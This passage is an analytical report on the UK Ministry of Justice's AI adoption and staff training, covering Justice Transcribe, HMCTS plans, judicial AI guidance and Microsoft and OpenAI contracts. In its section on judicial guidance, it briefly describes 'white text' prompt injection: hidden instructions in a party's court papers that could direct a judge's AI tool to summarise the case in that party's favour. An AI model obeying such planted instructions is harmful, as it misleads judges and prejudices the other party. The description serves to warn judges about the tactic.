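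Jake Richards, a government minister, told an MP in a written answer on 20 October 2025 that all staff now had a secure assistant (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The position was much the same a year later. In the *AI Action Plan Explorer* (2026), its online review of the plan's first year, the Ministry of Justice called Copilot Chat its "foundational offer" for everyone. It was giving the paid Microsoft 365 version to "priority roles" and using ChatGPT Enterprise for more complex and technical work.

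Access to an AI assistant is more useful to a policy official, who works at a computer all day, than to a prison officer on a wing, who may have neither a free computer nor Wi-Fi. The ministry admitted in the plan that "significant infrastructure gaps" remained. *'AI for all': MoJ launches AI action plan for civil servants* (Dunton, 2025) reported both this warning and the promise of an assistant for all. Richards did not say how many people used their assistant.

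Richards described the training in a second answer, also republished as Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025). The ministry had set up an AI for All hub for its staff, with training sessions, webinars and practical resources on using AI tools safely and responsibly. He did not call any of it compulsory, and he did not say how many staff had attended, how long the sessions lasted or whether anyone tested what people had learned.

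The Ministry of Justice marked building AI capability, a first-year task, in green on its online roadmap. This is weak evidence of success because the colours may only indicate each task's year. Every first-year task is green, every second-year task is yellow and every third-year task is blue.

In autumn 2025 the civil service ran a separate campaign, also called AI for All, which taught the basics of AI to staff in every department. Ministry staff could take part in both, so a figure for "AI for All" training may refer to either one.

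### Thirty minutes a day

The ministry's main evidence for the assistants comes from pilots in human resources, policy, probation and HMCTS, where they saved each user about 30 minutes a day. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Assistants* page reports more than 2,000 users in the pilot areas, or about 2% of the workforce.

The ministry did not say whether it had timed people's work or asked them to estimate the saving, and it did not mention a comparison group. Half an hour is plausible for someone who reads and writes all day, but multiplying it by 95,000 would overstate the total saving, because many staff spend most of a shift away from a screen. The pilots tested Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, while the assistant that everyone has is the more basic Copilot Chat.

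One staff member with ADHD called summaries of long reports "a lifesaver", and another produced a month's rota in minutes after giving the assistant the rules and the team's availability. The ministry reported that the pilots particularly helped people with accessibility needs or low digital confidence. If so, the assistants may be most useful to some of the 36%, but the ministry did not publish separate results for them.

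### The AI Talent Accelerator

The AI Talent Accelerator is for software engineers, data scientists and others already in digital jobs at the Ministry of Justice. In the plan, the ministry described it as a hands-on course in machine learning. Staff would work on real justice problems in the style of a hackathon, an event where small teams quickly build a prototype. The Justice AI Unit would lead the course with the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team that helps departments with technology. The ministry did not set a number of places or a start date.

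The ministry wrote that it would "scale" the course, so some version probably existed already. This was most likely the AI Accelerator, which GDS launched for the whole of government in March 2025. According to the UK government's *New bootcamp upskills Whitehall coders into AI specialists*, the first round had 25 places and included Ministry of Justice staff. The training company Decoded helped deliver it. But GDS does not use the ministry's name for the course, so the ministry may have meant a separate version.

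The Government Digital Service (GDS) course takes 12 weeks, with two days of learning a week. According to GDS's *Celebrating AI Appreciation Day with AI Accelerator* (2025), it is mainly for data scientists at Senior Executive Officer and Grade 7, the two grades above the academy's interns. Applicants first assess their own skills to check they can keep up. The online workshops cover responsible AI, generative models, data quality and cloud services.

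Participants spend a third of the course on hackathons and real projects. They learn to build a complete application: they train a model, build a web page where other people can use it, and package the software so that it runs reliably on other computers. One participant built a prototype for predicting solar power output. A ministry data scientist could use the same methods to forecast demand for prison places.

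This is much more thorough than a webinar, but it reaches very few people. Twenty-four data scientists finished the first round. Another 25 people, from 17 public bodies, completed the second in January 2026, bringing the total across government to 49. If the ministry was one of those 17 bodies, it had at most nine graduates in the second round, because each of the other 16 had at least one. If it wasn't, it had none.

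The Government Digital Service (GDS) also began to offer courses for a single department's staff, which the department pays for. Northern Ireland's statistics agency was the first to use this option. The Ministry of Justice could expand the training in the same way, but GDS's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) does not mention a course for the ministry. The ministry has sent people on the cross-government course, but there is no good evidence that it had expanded the training by March 2026.

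### The skills needed to control AI

In the plan, the ministry listed the skills that people need for "meaningful human control" over AI. It had digital specialists in mind, but a probation officer who approves an AI summary needs the same skills. The ministry did not illustrate them. The examples here apply each skill to the kind of work its staff do:

- Algorithmic literacy means understanding roughly how a tool produces its answers. An officer who knows that a language model can omit or invent details will check its summary of a meeting against the transcript.
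- Insight into risk and ethics means seeing who could be harmed. A caseworker with this skill would not paste a victim's address into a chatbot that the ministry had not approved.
- Sound judgement means weighing the AI's advice against the circumstances. The ministry has a tool that uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents the prisoner may be involved in over the next year. An officer who has just heard two prisoners arguing over a debt knows something that the estimate leaves out.
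- Clear communication means raising concerns and guiding other users. If a transcription tool keeps mishearing a local place name, an officer should report it with examples and warn colleagues in the meantime.

Writing the plan required this kind of judgement too. The Justice AI Unit's *Co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice* describes ChatGPT Enterprise as an invaluable help with drafting and reviewing, but reports that even its advanced reasoning model lacked "contextual awareness". AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, but they still cannot take account of events nobody has told them about, such as an argument on a prison wing.

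The ministry also promised to invest in training for leaders, policymakers, lawyers and frontline staff, covering the benefits and risks of AI and how to use it responsibly and legally. These groups need to learn different things. A leader may have to decide whether to extend a tool to more offices, a lawyer whether the ministry is allowed to use it for a particular purpose, and a probation officer whether its notes of a meeting are accurate.

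The plan does not describe a course for any of these groups. It also sets no minimum hours, target or deadline, so it is hard to judge whether the ministry has kept the promise. Most of these staff may learn through the AI for All hub. In April 2026 Richards told an MP that policy staff used AI to brainstorm, clarify drafts and search public information, but he did not describe how they had learned to use it well.

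### AI Champions

AI Champions are staff who help their colleagues use AI tools and report problems to the Justice AI Unit. The ministry also hoped they would build trust in AI and encourage people to find uses for it in their own line of work.

Champions suit a workforce spread across prisons, courts and probation offices. Staff who would never sign up for a webinar may be happy to ask a colleague for help. A champion in a prison also knows which tasks take up the most time there, and can tell the Justice AI Unit when a tool that works well at headquarters is no use on a prison wing.

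The ministry did not say in the plan how many champions it wanted, how it would choose and train them, or whether it would give them time for the role. One champion for every 100 staff would mean 950 people. They would need better training than their colleagues, because a champion who trusts AI too much could pass the habit on to a whole office. Richards did not mention the champions when he described the AI for All hub in October 2025, and the plan alone cannot show whether the network now works as intended.

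### Justice Transcribe

The ministry has given an AI tool for a specific task to more frontline staff in probation than in any other area. Probation officers use the tool, Justice Transcribe, to write up meetings with offenders. In October 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations* (So, 2025) reported that 1,000 officers would receive it. By September 2026, the ministry had extended it to more than 12,000.

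The earliest evidence came from the pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, where note-taking time fell by 50%. The ministry did not say how many officers took part, how it measured their time or whether the remaining time included checking the AI's notes. In another written answer, Parallel Parliament's *Probation* (2025), Richards said that early feedback and evaluations had been positive but gave no figures.

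The 25,000 hours that Lammy cited in February 2026 are weaker evidence, because nobody measured them. The ministry explained the calculation on the day of his speech, in the first edition of *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). A probation team had advised, as a "broad operational assumption", that the tool might save around 10 minutes a meeting. The ministry multiplied this by the number of meetings in its usage records from 7 October 2025.

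The ministry warned that this was "an illustrative estimate only". The estimate did not account for differences in meeting length or type, how officers used the tool, or the quality of the summaries. Lammy left out the warning, and the Justice AI Unit's web page *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* quotes him on the hours saved without including it.

The ministry kept the same assumption in the June and August editions of *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The table's September row applies this assumption to the number of meetings in the ministry's one-year review, which does not estimate hours.

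| Meetings up to | Meetings summarised | Hours saved, assuming 10 minutes a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,333 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1.2 million | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1.5 million | 250,000 |

Officers' use of the tool grew from about 8,000 meeting summaries a week in the first four months to about 45,000 a week between late July and mid-September. Spread across 12,000 officers, 45,000 is fewer than four meetings each. If the tool does save 10 minutes per meeting, the average officer saves a little under 40 minutes a week. That is useful, but much less than the 30 minutes a day that the ministry reports for its general AI assistants.

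Officers also seem to like it. By June 2026 they had submitted more than 63,000 ratings through the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5. The ministry pointed out that the ratings were voluntary and might not represent all users.

### The June 2026 forecast

In June 2026 the ministry made a bigger claim, that Justice Transcribe could free up "the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days" every year, according to *Lammy* (Dunton, 2026). At 24 hours a day, this is 450,000 hours, the same number that the ministry gave in its June data. That equals 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours, so readers who mistake the calendar days for working days will underestimate the saving.

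The 450,000 hours are a forecast, based on the ministry's assumptions about how many staff would use the tool, how much time it would save per meeting and how many meetings there would be in a year. The ministry warned that the result was not a measure of "observed time saved". Lammy nevertheless spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved", as though the ministry had measured the saving.

The forecast is plausible if the 10-minute assumption is correct. At the rate officers used the tool between June and mid-September 2026, that assumption gives roughly 390,000 to 430,000 hours a year. But growth in the number of meetings does not show that the assumption is correct. The ministry left the forecast out of its August edition, although the introduction still refers to one.

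### Why time saved is not enough

These figures cannot show whether training works. The ministry multiplies the number of meetings by a fixed 10 minutes, so the estimate for a given number of meetings does not depend on how many officers had taken a course or how good the notes were.

Even a proper measurement of time saved could mislead, because an officer who checks every AI summary saves less time than one who approves it unread. Suppose an offender mentions that he is back in touch with a former partner he once assaulted, and the AI leaves this out of its summary. If the officer does not check it, the next person to read the file will not learn about the danger. Good training might therefore reduce the time saved, at least at first.

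Testing accuracy would require comparing a sample of final notes with the recordings and counting the errors and omissions. Comparing the results for trained officers with those for similar untrained officers would then show whether the training helped. The ministry's three data releases do not include such a test or cite an independent evaluation. High ratings from officers are not a substitute, because they do not reflect mistakes the officers missed.

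The ministry is also behind on explaining the tool to the public. It promised in the plan to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's system for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. In September 2026, after Justice Transcribe had been used in 1.5 million meetings, the ministry still listed the tool's record as "in progress".

Accuracy will matter even more if the ministry uses the tool more widely. It is now piloting the tool in the courts, to draft notes of the interviews that probation staff use to write pre-sentence reports, which help judges decide on sentences. The pilot will examine the quality and consistency of the reports as well as efficiency, so it could provide better evidence than the figures on hours.

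In a paper on AI in the Probation Service, McClory Tiarks (2026) observes that lower costs and greater speed are particularly appealing while the criminal justice system is under such strain. The officers who would benefit most from automatic notes are overworked, so they also have the least time to check them.

### Trade union concerns

Unions already doubted the ministry's efforts to reduce probation workloads before Justice Transcribe reached every officer. In a joint bulletin, the probation officers' union Napo and the other unions called their employer's efforts "poorly thought-out" and expected them to bring little relief (Napo, 2025). They also said the employer had refused to take forward proposals practitioners had developed. They criticised the workload plans in general, not AI in particular.

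Workload was still a problem the following summer. Dunton (2026), in *Probation Service crisis is ‘worse than prisons’, union warns*, reported Napo's complaint that changes to the early release of prisoners did not account for the huge pressure on staff. Around 5,000 early releases were due to begin in October 2026. Napo complained in the same week that the ministry put the time saved by Justice Transcribe at 200,000 hours.

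Both could be right, because a tool can shorten the work on each meeting while the number of people to supervise goes up. The ministry wrote in the plan that officers in the pilots were spending the extra time on better engagement, analysis and decisions, but it gave no figures. Unions would have good reason to ask for figures, because managers could fill the time with more cases, leaving officers no less busy.

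The ministry also acknowledged in the plan that staff might resist AI if they feared its effect on their roles. It said AI should support human skill and judgement, "not replace it", and promised training, redesigned jobs and regular talks with the unions. Staff could raise concerns through forums, a dedicated mailbox and the AI Champions.

Elsewhere in the plan, however, the ministry called AI assistants "key to building leaner enabling services", which would free resources for the front line. Enabling services are support functions such as human resources. "Leaner" often means fewer people, so staff in those offices have more reason to worry about their jobs than prison or probation officers do. The ministry did not say whether it expected to cut posts.

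In its September 2026 review, the ministry said future AI work would follow "appropriate engagement and consultation requirements", including with trade unions "where relevant". This commits the ministry to consulting unions when the rules require it, but gives them no new right to delay or reject a tool.

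## AI training and guidance for court staff and judges

The ministry could give Justice Transcribe to every probation officer because they are all its employees. Courts are more complicated because judges and magistrates do not work for the ministry. HMCTS's employees include administrative staff and legal advisers, the lawyers who advise magistrates on law and procedure.

| Group | Employer | Who trains them | Whose AI rules they follow |
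|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative staff | HMCTS | HMCTS and the ministry | HMCTS's, and the judiciary's when they support a judge |
| Legal advisers | HMCTS | Judicial College | HMCTS's and the judiciary's |
| Judges and magistrates | None | Judicial College | The judiciary's |

### Why the ministry does not train judges

The government is a party to many of the cases that judges decide. In an asylum appeal, for example, the appellant challenges a Home Office decision. If another government department had taught the judge how far to trust an AI summary of the evidence, the appellant could reasonably doubt that the hearing was fair.

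The Lady Chief Justice, the Senior President of Tribunals and the Chief Coroner are legally responsible for judicial training, which the Judicial College provides on their behalf. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Judicial College (2026) wrote that training should be "led by the judiciary, for the judiciary" to protect judicial independence. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, similarly praised the College for "enabling judges to train judges" at a Royal Courts of Justice event (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Royal Courts of Justice event showcases the work of the Judicial College*).

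Ministers accept that the ministry can supply judges with AI software but cannot tell them how to use it. In November 2025 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told an MP that the judiciary had set its own policies on AI (Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025)). She added that judges, like the ministry's civil servants, had secure versions of Copilot.

Whoever chooses the software still has some influence over how judges work, but the judiciary now has a check on this. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will examine the legal, ethical and security issues before any new tool or use can go ahead.

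Legal advisers come under both systems. HMCTS employs them, but the College designs and delivers their training, and the judiciary's AI guidance applies to them. Under the guidance, judges should discuss AI with the staff who use it on their behalf. An HMCTS service manager must also approve that use if it is on a laptop from HMCTS or the ministry.

### The HMCTS adoption plan

HMCTS promised in September 2025 to test an AI adoption plan with judges, staff and others before publishing it, as reported in Family Law's *HMCTS sets out plans to accelerate responsible use of AI*. The announcement came on 5 June 2026 from O'Reilly (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, a post on the HMCTS blog. HMCTS appears to have published the plan only as a one-page summary, dated April 2026. In it, HMCTS (2026) set four priorities:

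- solve real problems, using AI only where it adds value;
- start small, test, learn and then expand;
- support staff through training, guidance and involvement;
- use AI responsibly, putting safety, fairness and governance first.

HMCTS is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. The summary includes no timetable or budget, and HMCTS did not say which use would come first.

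O'Reilly wrote that HMCTS was investing in "training and support" so that staff would have the skills and confidence to use AI safely. He did not name a course or say how many people had attended one. HMCTS has around 19,000 staff (HMCTS, 2026). They can presumably use the ministry's AI for All hub, but a clerk cannot learn how to check an anonymised judgment from a general webinar.

O'Reilly also listed nine principles, one of which is that people should be able to challenge what an AI system produces. This matters particularly to administrative staff, because a person who thinks a computer has misread a form will probably complain first to whoever answers the phone. HMCTS promised "proportionate and accessible processes" for such challenges but did not describe them. The one-page summary lists the other eight principles but omits this one, perhaps only for lack of space.

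Some staff will use tools outside the four main uses. HMCTS's *Strategic engagement group meeting chair's summary March 2026* (2026) describes software under development to process divorce and probate documents and to sort emails. HMCTS may also add Genesys Copilot, part of its telephone system, to support call monitoring and staff wellbeing. Staff handling divorces would need to notice when the software misreads a date on a marriage certificate, and those answering calls would reasonably want to know what their managers can see.

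HMCTS told staff in the summary that AI "reduces admin, not roles", which may not be very reassuring to clerks whose work is mostly administrative. O'Reilly was more cautious, writing that the content of some roles may change and that HMCTS would engage with unions "where and when we need to".

### The judiciary's guidance

The judiciary first issued AI guidance in December 2023 and has updated it twice, most recently in October 2025. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world, to check every AI answer before relying on it, and to look out for bias. Judges are personally responsible for what goes out in their name and "must always read the underlying documents".

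The guidance accepts the use of AI to summarise text, suggest topics for a presentation, and handle emails and memos. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or to find new legal information that the judge cannot verify. One reason it gives is that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning, though this argument is weaker with newer models.

The main limit on judges' use of AI is that it may not decide a case or replace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, however good the models are. According to Scottish Legal News, this rule comes from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued on 9 October 2026. Earlier in the year Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and so head of civil justice, had suggested that people might one day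 prefer machines, which would be faster and cheaper than human judges. Birss, who was due to succeed him in November, ruled out decisions by machines for now.

The statement also restricts which tools judges may use. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that an approved tool must keep its data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off. These restrictions protect confidential papers, but without web access the tool cannot look up a Court of Appeal judgment from the previous week. Judges need to know this because an answer that misses such a judgment may be worded just as confidently as one that includes it.

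The guidance also lists signs that a party may have used AI to prepare documents, such as unfamiliar cases, American spelling and leftover chatbot text. It also covers "white text", instructions in white letters on a white page that a person cannot see but an AI system can read. A party could use it to tell the judge's software to summarise the case in that party's favour. A judge who reads the document may well notice that the summary does not match it.

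People without lawyers may get particularly poor answers from chatbots. Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic, analysed more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people asked a legal tool based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. She found that 70% contained no facts about the person's situation (Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). Under the guidance, judges should ask such litigants what checks they have made and remind them that they are responsible for what they give the court.

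Judges do not generally have to disclose their use of AI in preparing a judgment. Judge McNall, a part-time tax judge, disclosed that in 2025 he used it to summarise documents for a ruling. In Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he explained that it was a discrete procedural matter, with everything in writing and no witness whose honesty he had to assess. Because disclosure is voluntary, people outside the judiciary cannot tell how typical his use of AI is.

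### What judges learn about AI

The Judicial College runs about 1,700 live courses a year. In its strategy, it promised training and resources on the "responsible use of artificial intelligence". It said in January 2026 that it trains about 24,000 people and in May that it trains about 30,000, without explaining the difference.

However, the prospectus for 2026 to 2027 does not list a live course on using AI. It mentions AI once, in a seminar for employment judges that covers AI in the workplace as a topic in employment law (Judicial College, 2026). The seminar helps judges decide claims such as one from a worker whose employer used AI to dismiss him, but it does not teach them to use Copilot. The two courses for legal advisers cover supporting the committees that oversee magistrates' training and appraisal, and mentoring trainees.

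Judges may still receive AI training that the prospectus does not list. It leaves out induction courses and does not itemise webinars or online modules, and a live course on another subject may include a session on AI. The College also produced a guide to Copilot Chat, which became available to judges by April 2025 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). According to the October 2026 statement, the College will continue to offer AI training in person and online, with recordings for later use. The judiciary has not published attendance figures and does not appear to make this training compulsory.

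The best evidence of what judges learn comes from the immigration tribunals, which had a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials for a restricted version of Copilot. Judges learn to use it to outline a case, index the evidence, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute. They can then put that list into a template for the decision. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, said judges would arrive at hearings better prepared because this work was already done.

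The materials tell judges not to use AI for analysis, but it is hard to say where analysis begins. A judge may ask Copilot whether a draft decision has dealt with everything in the summaries of the evidence and arguments, which could catch an oversight. But if the AI left a point out of the summary, it may miss the same point when it checks the decision, and the judge will be wrongly reassured that nothing is missing. Listing the disputed issues carries a similar risk, since an omitted issue may get little attention at the hearing.

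Barristers and AI experts told the newspaper that current models were unreliable and needed close monitoring. HMCTS replied that its tool was mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate and did not weigh evidence. The reply does not fully answer the criticism, because the training materials cover much more than dictation. HMCTS may have been describing the transcription tool while the critics were worried about Copilot.

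### Transcription, search and anonymisation

The transcription tool is a version of Justice Transcribe that is being trialled in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber. The Justice AI Unit says on its *Our Work* page that the tool transcribes evidence, arguments and spoken decisions during hearings, then turns them into structured notes. The unit reports less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions, but gives no figures.

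A judge who no longer takes notes can watch and listen more closely, but loses a record of what seemed important at the time and has to catch any transcript errors later. One missing "not" in an appellant's account of an arrest could make it look inconsistent, which may decide whether the judge believes it.

Many appellants give evidence through an interpreter. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has reservations about using AI for interpretation. Its vice-president, Brett Dixon, argued in Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026) that a human interpreter is needed to capture "subtleties and cultural nuances", and that errors could cause miscarriages of justice. HMCTS does not list interpretation among its four uses, so the objection does not apply directly to the pilot. But an English transcript records the interpreter's words, not the appellant's,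 so even an accurate transcript will repeat any mistranslation. Judges need to remember this when the text looks official.

The ministry has an AI assistant for court staff that searches about 300 procedural documents and gives a short answer with a link to the source (Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing*). Staff need to open the link and check the answer in context. For example, if a clerk asks how long a party has to appeal, the assistant might give the correct period for a different kind of case. That period would appear in the linked source, so the clerk would have to read the surrounding paragraph to notice the mistake.

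Judges already use AI to help anonymise judgments, especially in family cases. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that, according to Birss, the judge writes the judgment as usual and the AI then suggests changes, which the judge can accept or reject. Removing names is easier than spotting details that identify people indirectly. If a judgment calls a child's father "the only dentist in the village", his neighbours can identify the whole family, so the judge has to think about what local readers already know.

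### Checking a summary

In his review of the criminal courts, Sir Brian Leveson suggested that courts could use AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions, such as which witnesses have to attend. In a magistrates' court, the legal adviser would often be the person checking the summary.

Suppose a man denies assaulting his former partner, and the magistrates have to plan the trial. According to the AI summary given to the adviser, a neighbour saw the man push her, and she had a cut lip. In his statement, the neighbour wrote that he heard shouting, opened his door and saw her on the floor with the man standing over her. He did not see a push, so that detail in the summary is invented. The summary also omits an important fact from the last page of the woman's statement, where she wrote that she was afraid to face the man in court.

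An adviser could find both errors in four steps:

1. Read the statements before the summary, so that the summary does not influence the reading.
2. Find the passage that supports each sentence of the summary. No passage supports the push.
3. List what the magistrates have to decide, and look for each item in the statements. One item is whether a witness needs a screen, which leads the adviser to the woman's fear and shows that the summary left it out.
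4. Correct the summary before the magistrates see it, and report both errors to the team that runs the tool.

The third step is the hardest. Links from the summary to the statements would speed up the second step but wouldn't help with the third, because a missing fact has no link. The omission could also do more harm here. The defence will probably notice that a witness never saw a push, but if nobody arranges a screen, the woman may feel unable to give evidence on the day and the court may have to postpone the trial.

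As with probation notes, a proper check reduces the time saved. The adviser still has to read everything, and saves time mainly on writing and perhaps on navigating a large file.

Invented facts are a problem in official work. In January 2026 a review found that Copilot had generated a reference to a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place, Nation.Cymru reported. The match appeared in a police report that helped to justify banning Maccabi fans from a game. Looking up the fixture would have exposed the error.

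Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, has argued that future lawyers should train without AI so that they can supervise it later (Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*). He thinks AI may lead to a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges. The assault case supports his point about training, since an adviser who has planned many trials without AI knows to ask about a screen. Trainees could write their own summaries first and then compare them with the AI's, which would teach them both to work without AI and to supervise it.

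### J-AI and the legal assistants

J-AI, the scheduling assistant that Lammy described in his February speech, is for listing, which means deciding when courts hear cases. In a press release of 9 June 2026, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the government said judges were planning to use a new AI tool to identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings together. Its users need to know what the data leave out. For example, a case may look ready because both sides have filed their papers, even though a key witness has just gone into hospital.

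In an answer of 9 March, Sackman set out how HMCTS would judge the listing pilot (Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026)). HMCTS will look at the amount of administrative work, the speed and consistency of listing, accuracy and the need to redo work, and the use of court capacity. It will also ask staff and judges how usable the tool is and how confident they are in it.

These measures, which include accuracy, are sensible for a scheduling tool. But the tool could do well on all of them by filling courtrooms at short notice, which would give victims and defendants less time to arrange childcare or leave from work. Sackman expected to publish an evaluation to government research standards only if the project went beyond the pilot, so the public may never learn why if HMCTS drops the tool.

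The AI legal assistants are at an earlier stage. The government announced in the June release that it would develop them with legal experts and AI companies to help legal professionals in the Crown Court with research and case analysis. These are the two tasks for which the judiciary's guidance does not recommend that judges use AI. The plan does not directly contradict the guidance, because the assistants are for legal professionals and staff, and a specialised tool may be more reliable than a public chatbot. Judges will still have to assess arguments that lawyers prepared with the assistants.

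An MP asked what standards would apply during the trials. A justice minister answered on 17 July that the ministry tests any AI tool for accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before using it, and that a "suitably qualified person" reviews the results (Parallel Parliament). The trials had not yet begun. The minister did not give a pass mark, such as a maximum number of wrong citations per hundred, or explain what would make a reviewer suitably qualified. Training depends on the qualifications required, because they determine whether a paralegal could check the research or only an experienced barrister could.

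Ian Jeffrey, the Law Society's chief executive, called for the Crown Court pilot to be thoroughly evaluated and the results published (Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*). He said technology could not replace "vital funding and additional court staff".

### Effects on people seeking justice

Most of the published evidence is about efficiency. In August 2026 Sargeant reviewed AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research. According to Jones, only seven of the 45 tools Sargeant focused on had any public evaluation data. Sargeant found little evidence on whether people understood what was happening in their case or felt that the process was fair. The organisations themselves made many of the claims about speed and satisfaction, without publishing a method.

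Sargeant's review did not include criminal justice, so it does not directly cover the Crown Court assistants. It does apply to tribunals, and the immigration pilot fits her description, with reports of faster decisions but no figures or accounts from appellants. Sargeant accepted that a faster system can itself improve access to justice.

In September 2026, Sackman made the government's case for adopting AI quickly, telling City lawyers that she did not want a "two-tier system" in which leading law firms use the latest AI and then arrive at a court "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose (2026), in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). She gave transcription and summary tools for judges as examples of what the ministry was adopting.

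The concern is fair because a court that works entirely by hand may struggle with the volume of material that well-equipped firms can produce. It is a reason to adopt AI, but it does not answer Sargeant's question about how AI affects the people in the case. The immigration pilot could begin to answer that question if HMCTS asked appellants whether they understood the decisions in their cases, and compared how often higher judges overturn decisions prepared with and without AI.

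## Microsoft, OpenAI and the smaller companies involved

Much of the AI that judges and the ministry's staff are learning to use comes from private companies. Microsoft supplies Copilot and OpenAI supplies ChatGPT. Two British start-ups, Taught by Humans and Pair, have helped staff with AI. None of the four companies has a published role in the Justice AI Academy.

Microsoft hosted Lammy's speech and sells software to the ministry, but this does not make it a partner in the academy. A company can do either without training the ministry's staff or helping to run the academy.

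### No named partner in the academy

Lammy added to the confusion when, straight after mentioning the academy and the fellowship, he spoke of "creating an unprecedented partnership between the public and private sectors". Computer Weekly reported this partnership as one of the aims of the two schemes. In the speech, however, the phrase ends a longer list that also includes closer ties with Microsoft and trials of products from British start-ups. Lammy was most likely referring to the whole list.

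Microsoft did not claim a part in the academy either. Its account of the event, which about 6,000 people attended, does not mention the academy (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft would probably have mentioned it there if the company had been helping to launch it.

The ministry's action plan describes the academy without naming a partner. The ministry advertised the internships itself, and they were in its own AI team. Interns may well use Microsoft or OpenAI software, but that would make the companies suppliers rather than partners. There is no sign of a sponsorship agreement, though an unpublished one is possible.

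The venue is weak evidence of a partnership. Lammy had also spoken at an OpenAI conference on 23 October 2025. The Ministry of Justice's press release that day, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, also promoted Justice Transcribe, which the ministry calls an in-house tool.

### Microsoft

The ministry buys Microsoft's products through a reseller, Trustmarque. The government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), records a contract worth £332,575,000 for Microsoft software subscriptions over four years. A second record, *Microsoft Azure Licenced Solution Provider 2026* (Contracts Finder, 2026), lists £65.6 million for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

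Neither figure is the price of Copilot. Copilot is not listed in the subscription record, and contracts like this usually cover email and ordinary office programs too. The amount better reflects how much the ministry relies on Microsoft in general. It averages about £83 million a year, nearly seven times the extra £12 million that Lammy promised for the ministry's AI work.

Neither contract resulted from Lammy's promise to strengthen the relationship with Microsoft. The subscriptions had started nine months before his speech, and bidding for the Azure contract had closed in November 2025.

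Microsoft's forward deployed engineers are working with the Justice AI Unit, which is a better sign of a close relationship. They are helping to design tools for the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates concerns about people who manage the affairs of someone who may lack mental capacity. According to the Ministry of Justice, one tool in a live pilot sorts financial transactions into categories. If a man controls his mother's bank account, for example, an investigator could see her care home fees and the cash withdrawals in separate groups, but would still have to decide whether the withdrawals are suspicious.

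The ministry is checking how accurate the tool is, how much time it saves and how usable it is in real investigations. The ministry did not say when Microsoft's engineers started, so their work may also have begun before the speech.

### OpenAI

The ministry was the first government department to pilot ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations. It has not published the dates of the pilot or the number of users. Officials used ChatGPT Enterprise to help write the action plan, so the pilot was running by July 2025. In *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice*, Hasford (2025) compared the experience to walking along a mountain ridge, because it required balance and judgement. Hasford and Brown both give their title as "AI Fellow", so the fellowship probably has at least two members.

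OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*, published on 22 October 2025, announced a larger agreement to give ChatGPT Enterprise to 2,500 ministry employees, about 2.6% of the workforce. OpenAI called the pilot successful and said it had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but did not say how much.

The Ministry of Justice paid £844,175 for 2,500 licences for a year from 1 October 2025, or about £28 a month for each user, according to its *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*, an agreement with the reseller CDW. The Contracts Finder (2025) notice for the same purchase gives a total of £6,753,400, which is a ceiling based on 10,000 licences for two years at the same price.

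| Product | Reseller | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft software subscriptions | Trustmarque | May 2025 to May 2029 | £332,575,000 |
| Microsoft Azure | Trustmarque | June 2026 to May 2030 | £65,600,000 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, 2,500 licences | CDW | October 2025 to September 2026 | £844,175 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, if the ministry used every option | CDW | October 2025 to September 2027 | £6,753,400 |

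The ministry left the number of licences out of its press release and emphasised OpenAI's plan to let business customers store their data in the UK. The ministry would be the first to benefit. UK storage may make it easier to meet data protection requirements, but the ministry still depends on an American company for the software.

In a press release about OpenAI, the ministry also forecast that AI would save up to 240,000 days of work a year. This forecast covers AI across the whole ministry, including Justice Transcribe.

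In its September 2026 review, the ministry described ChatGPT as a complement to Copilot and said it was still using evaluations to inform its decisions about future use. It could extend the contract for a second year from 1 October.

### Taught by Humans and the Reverse Pitch

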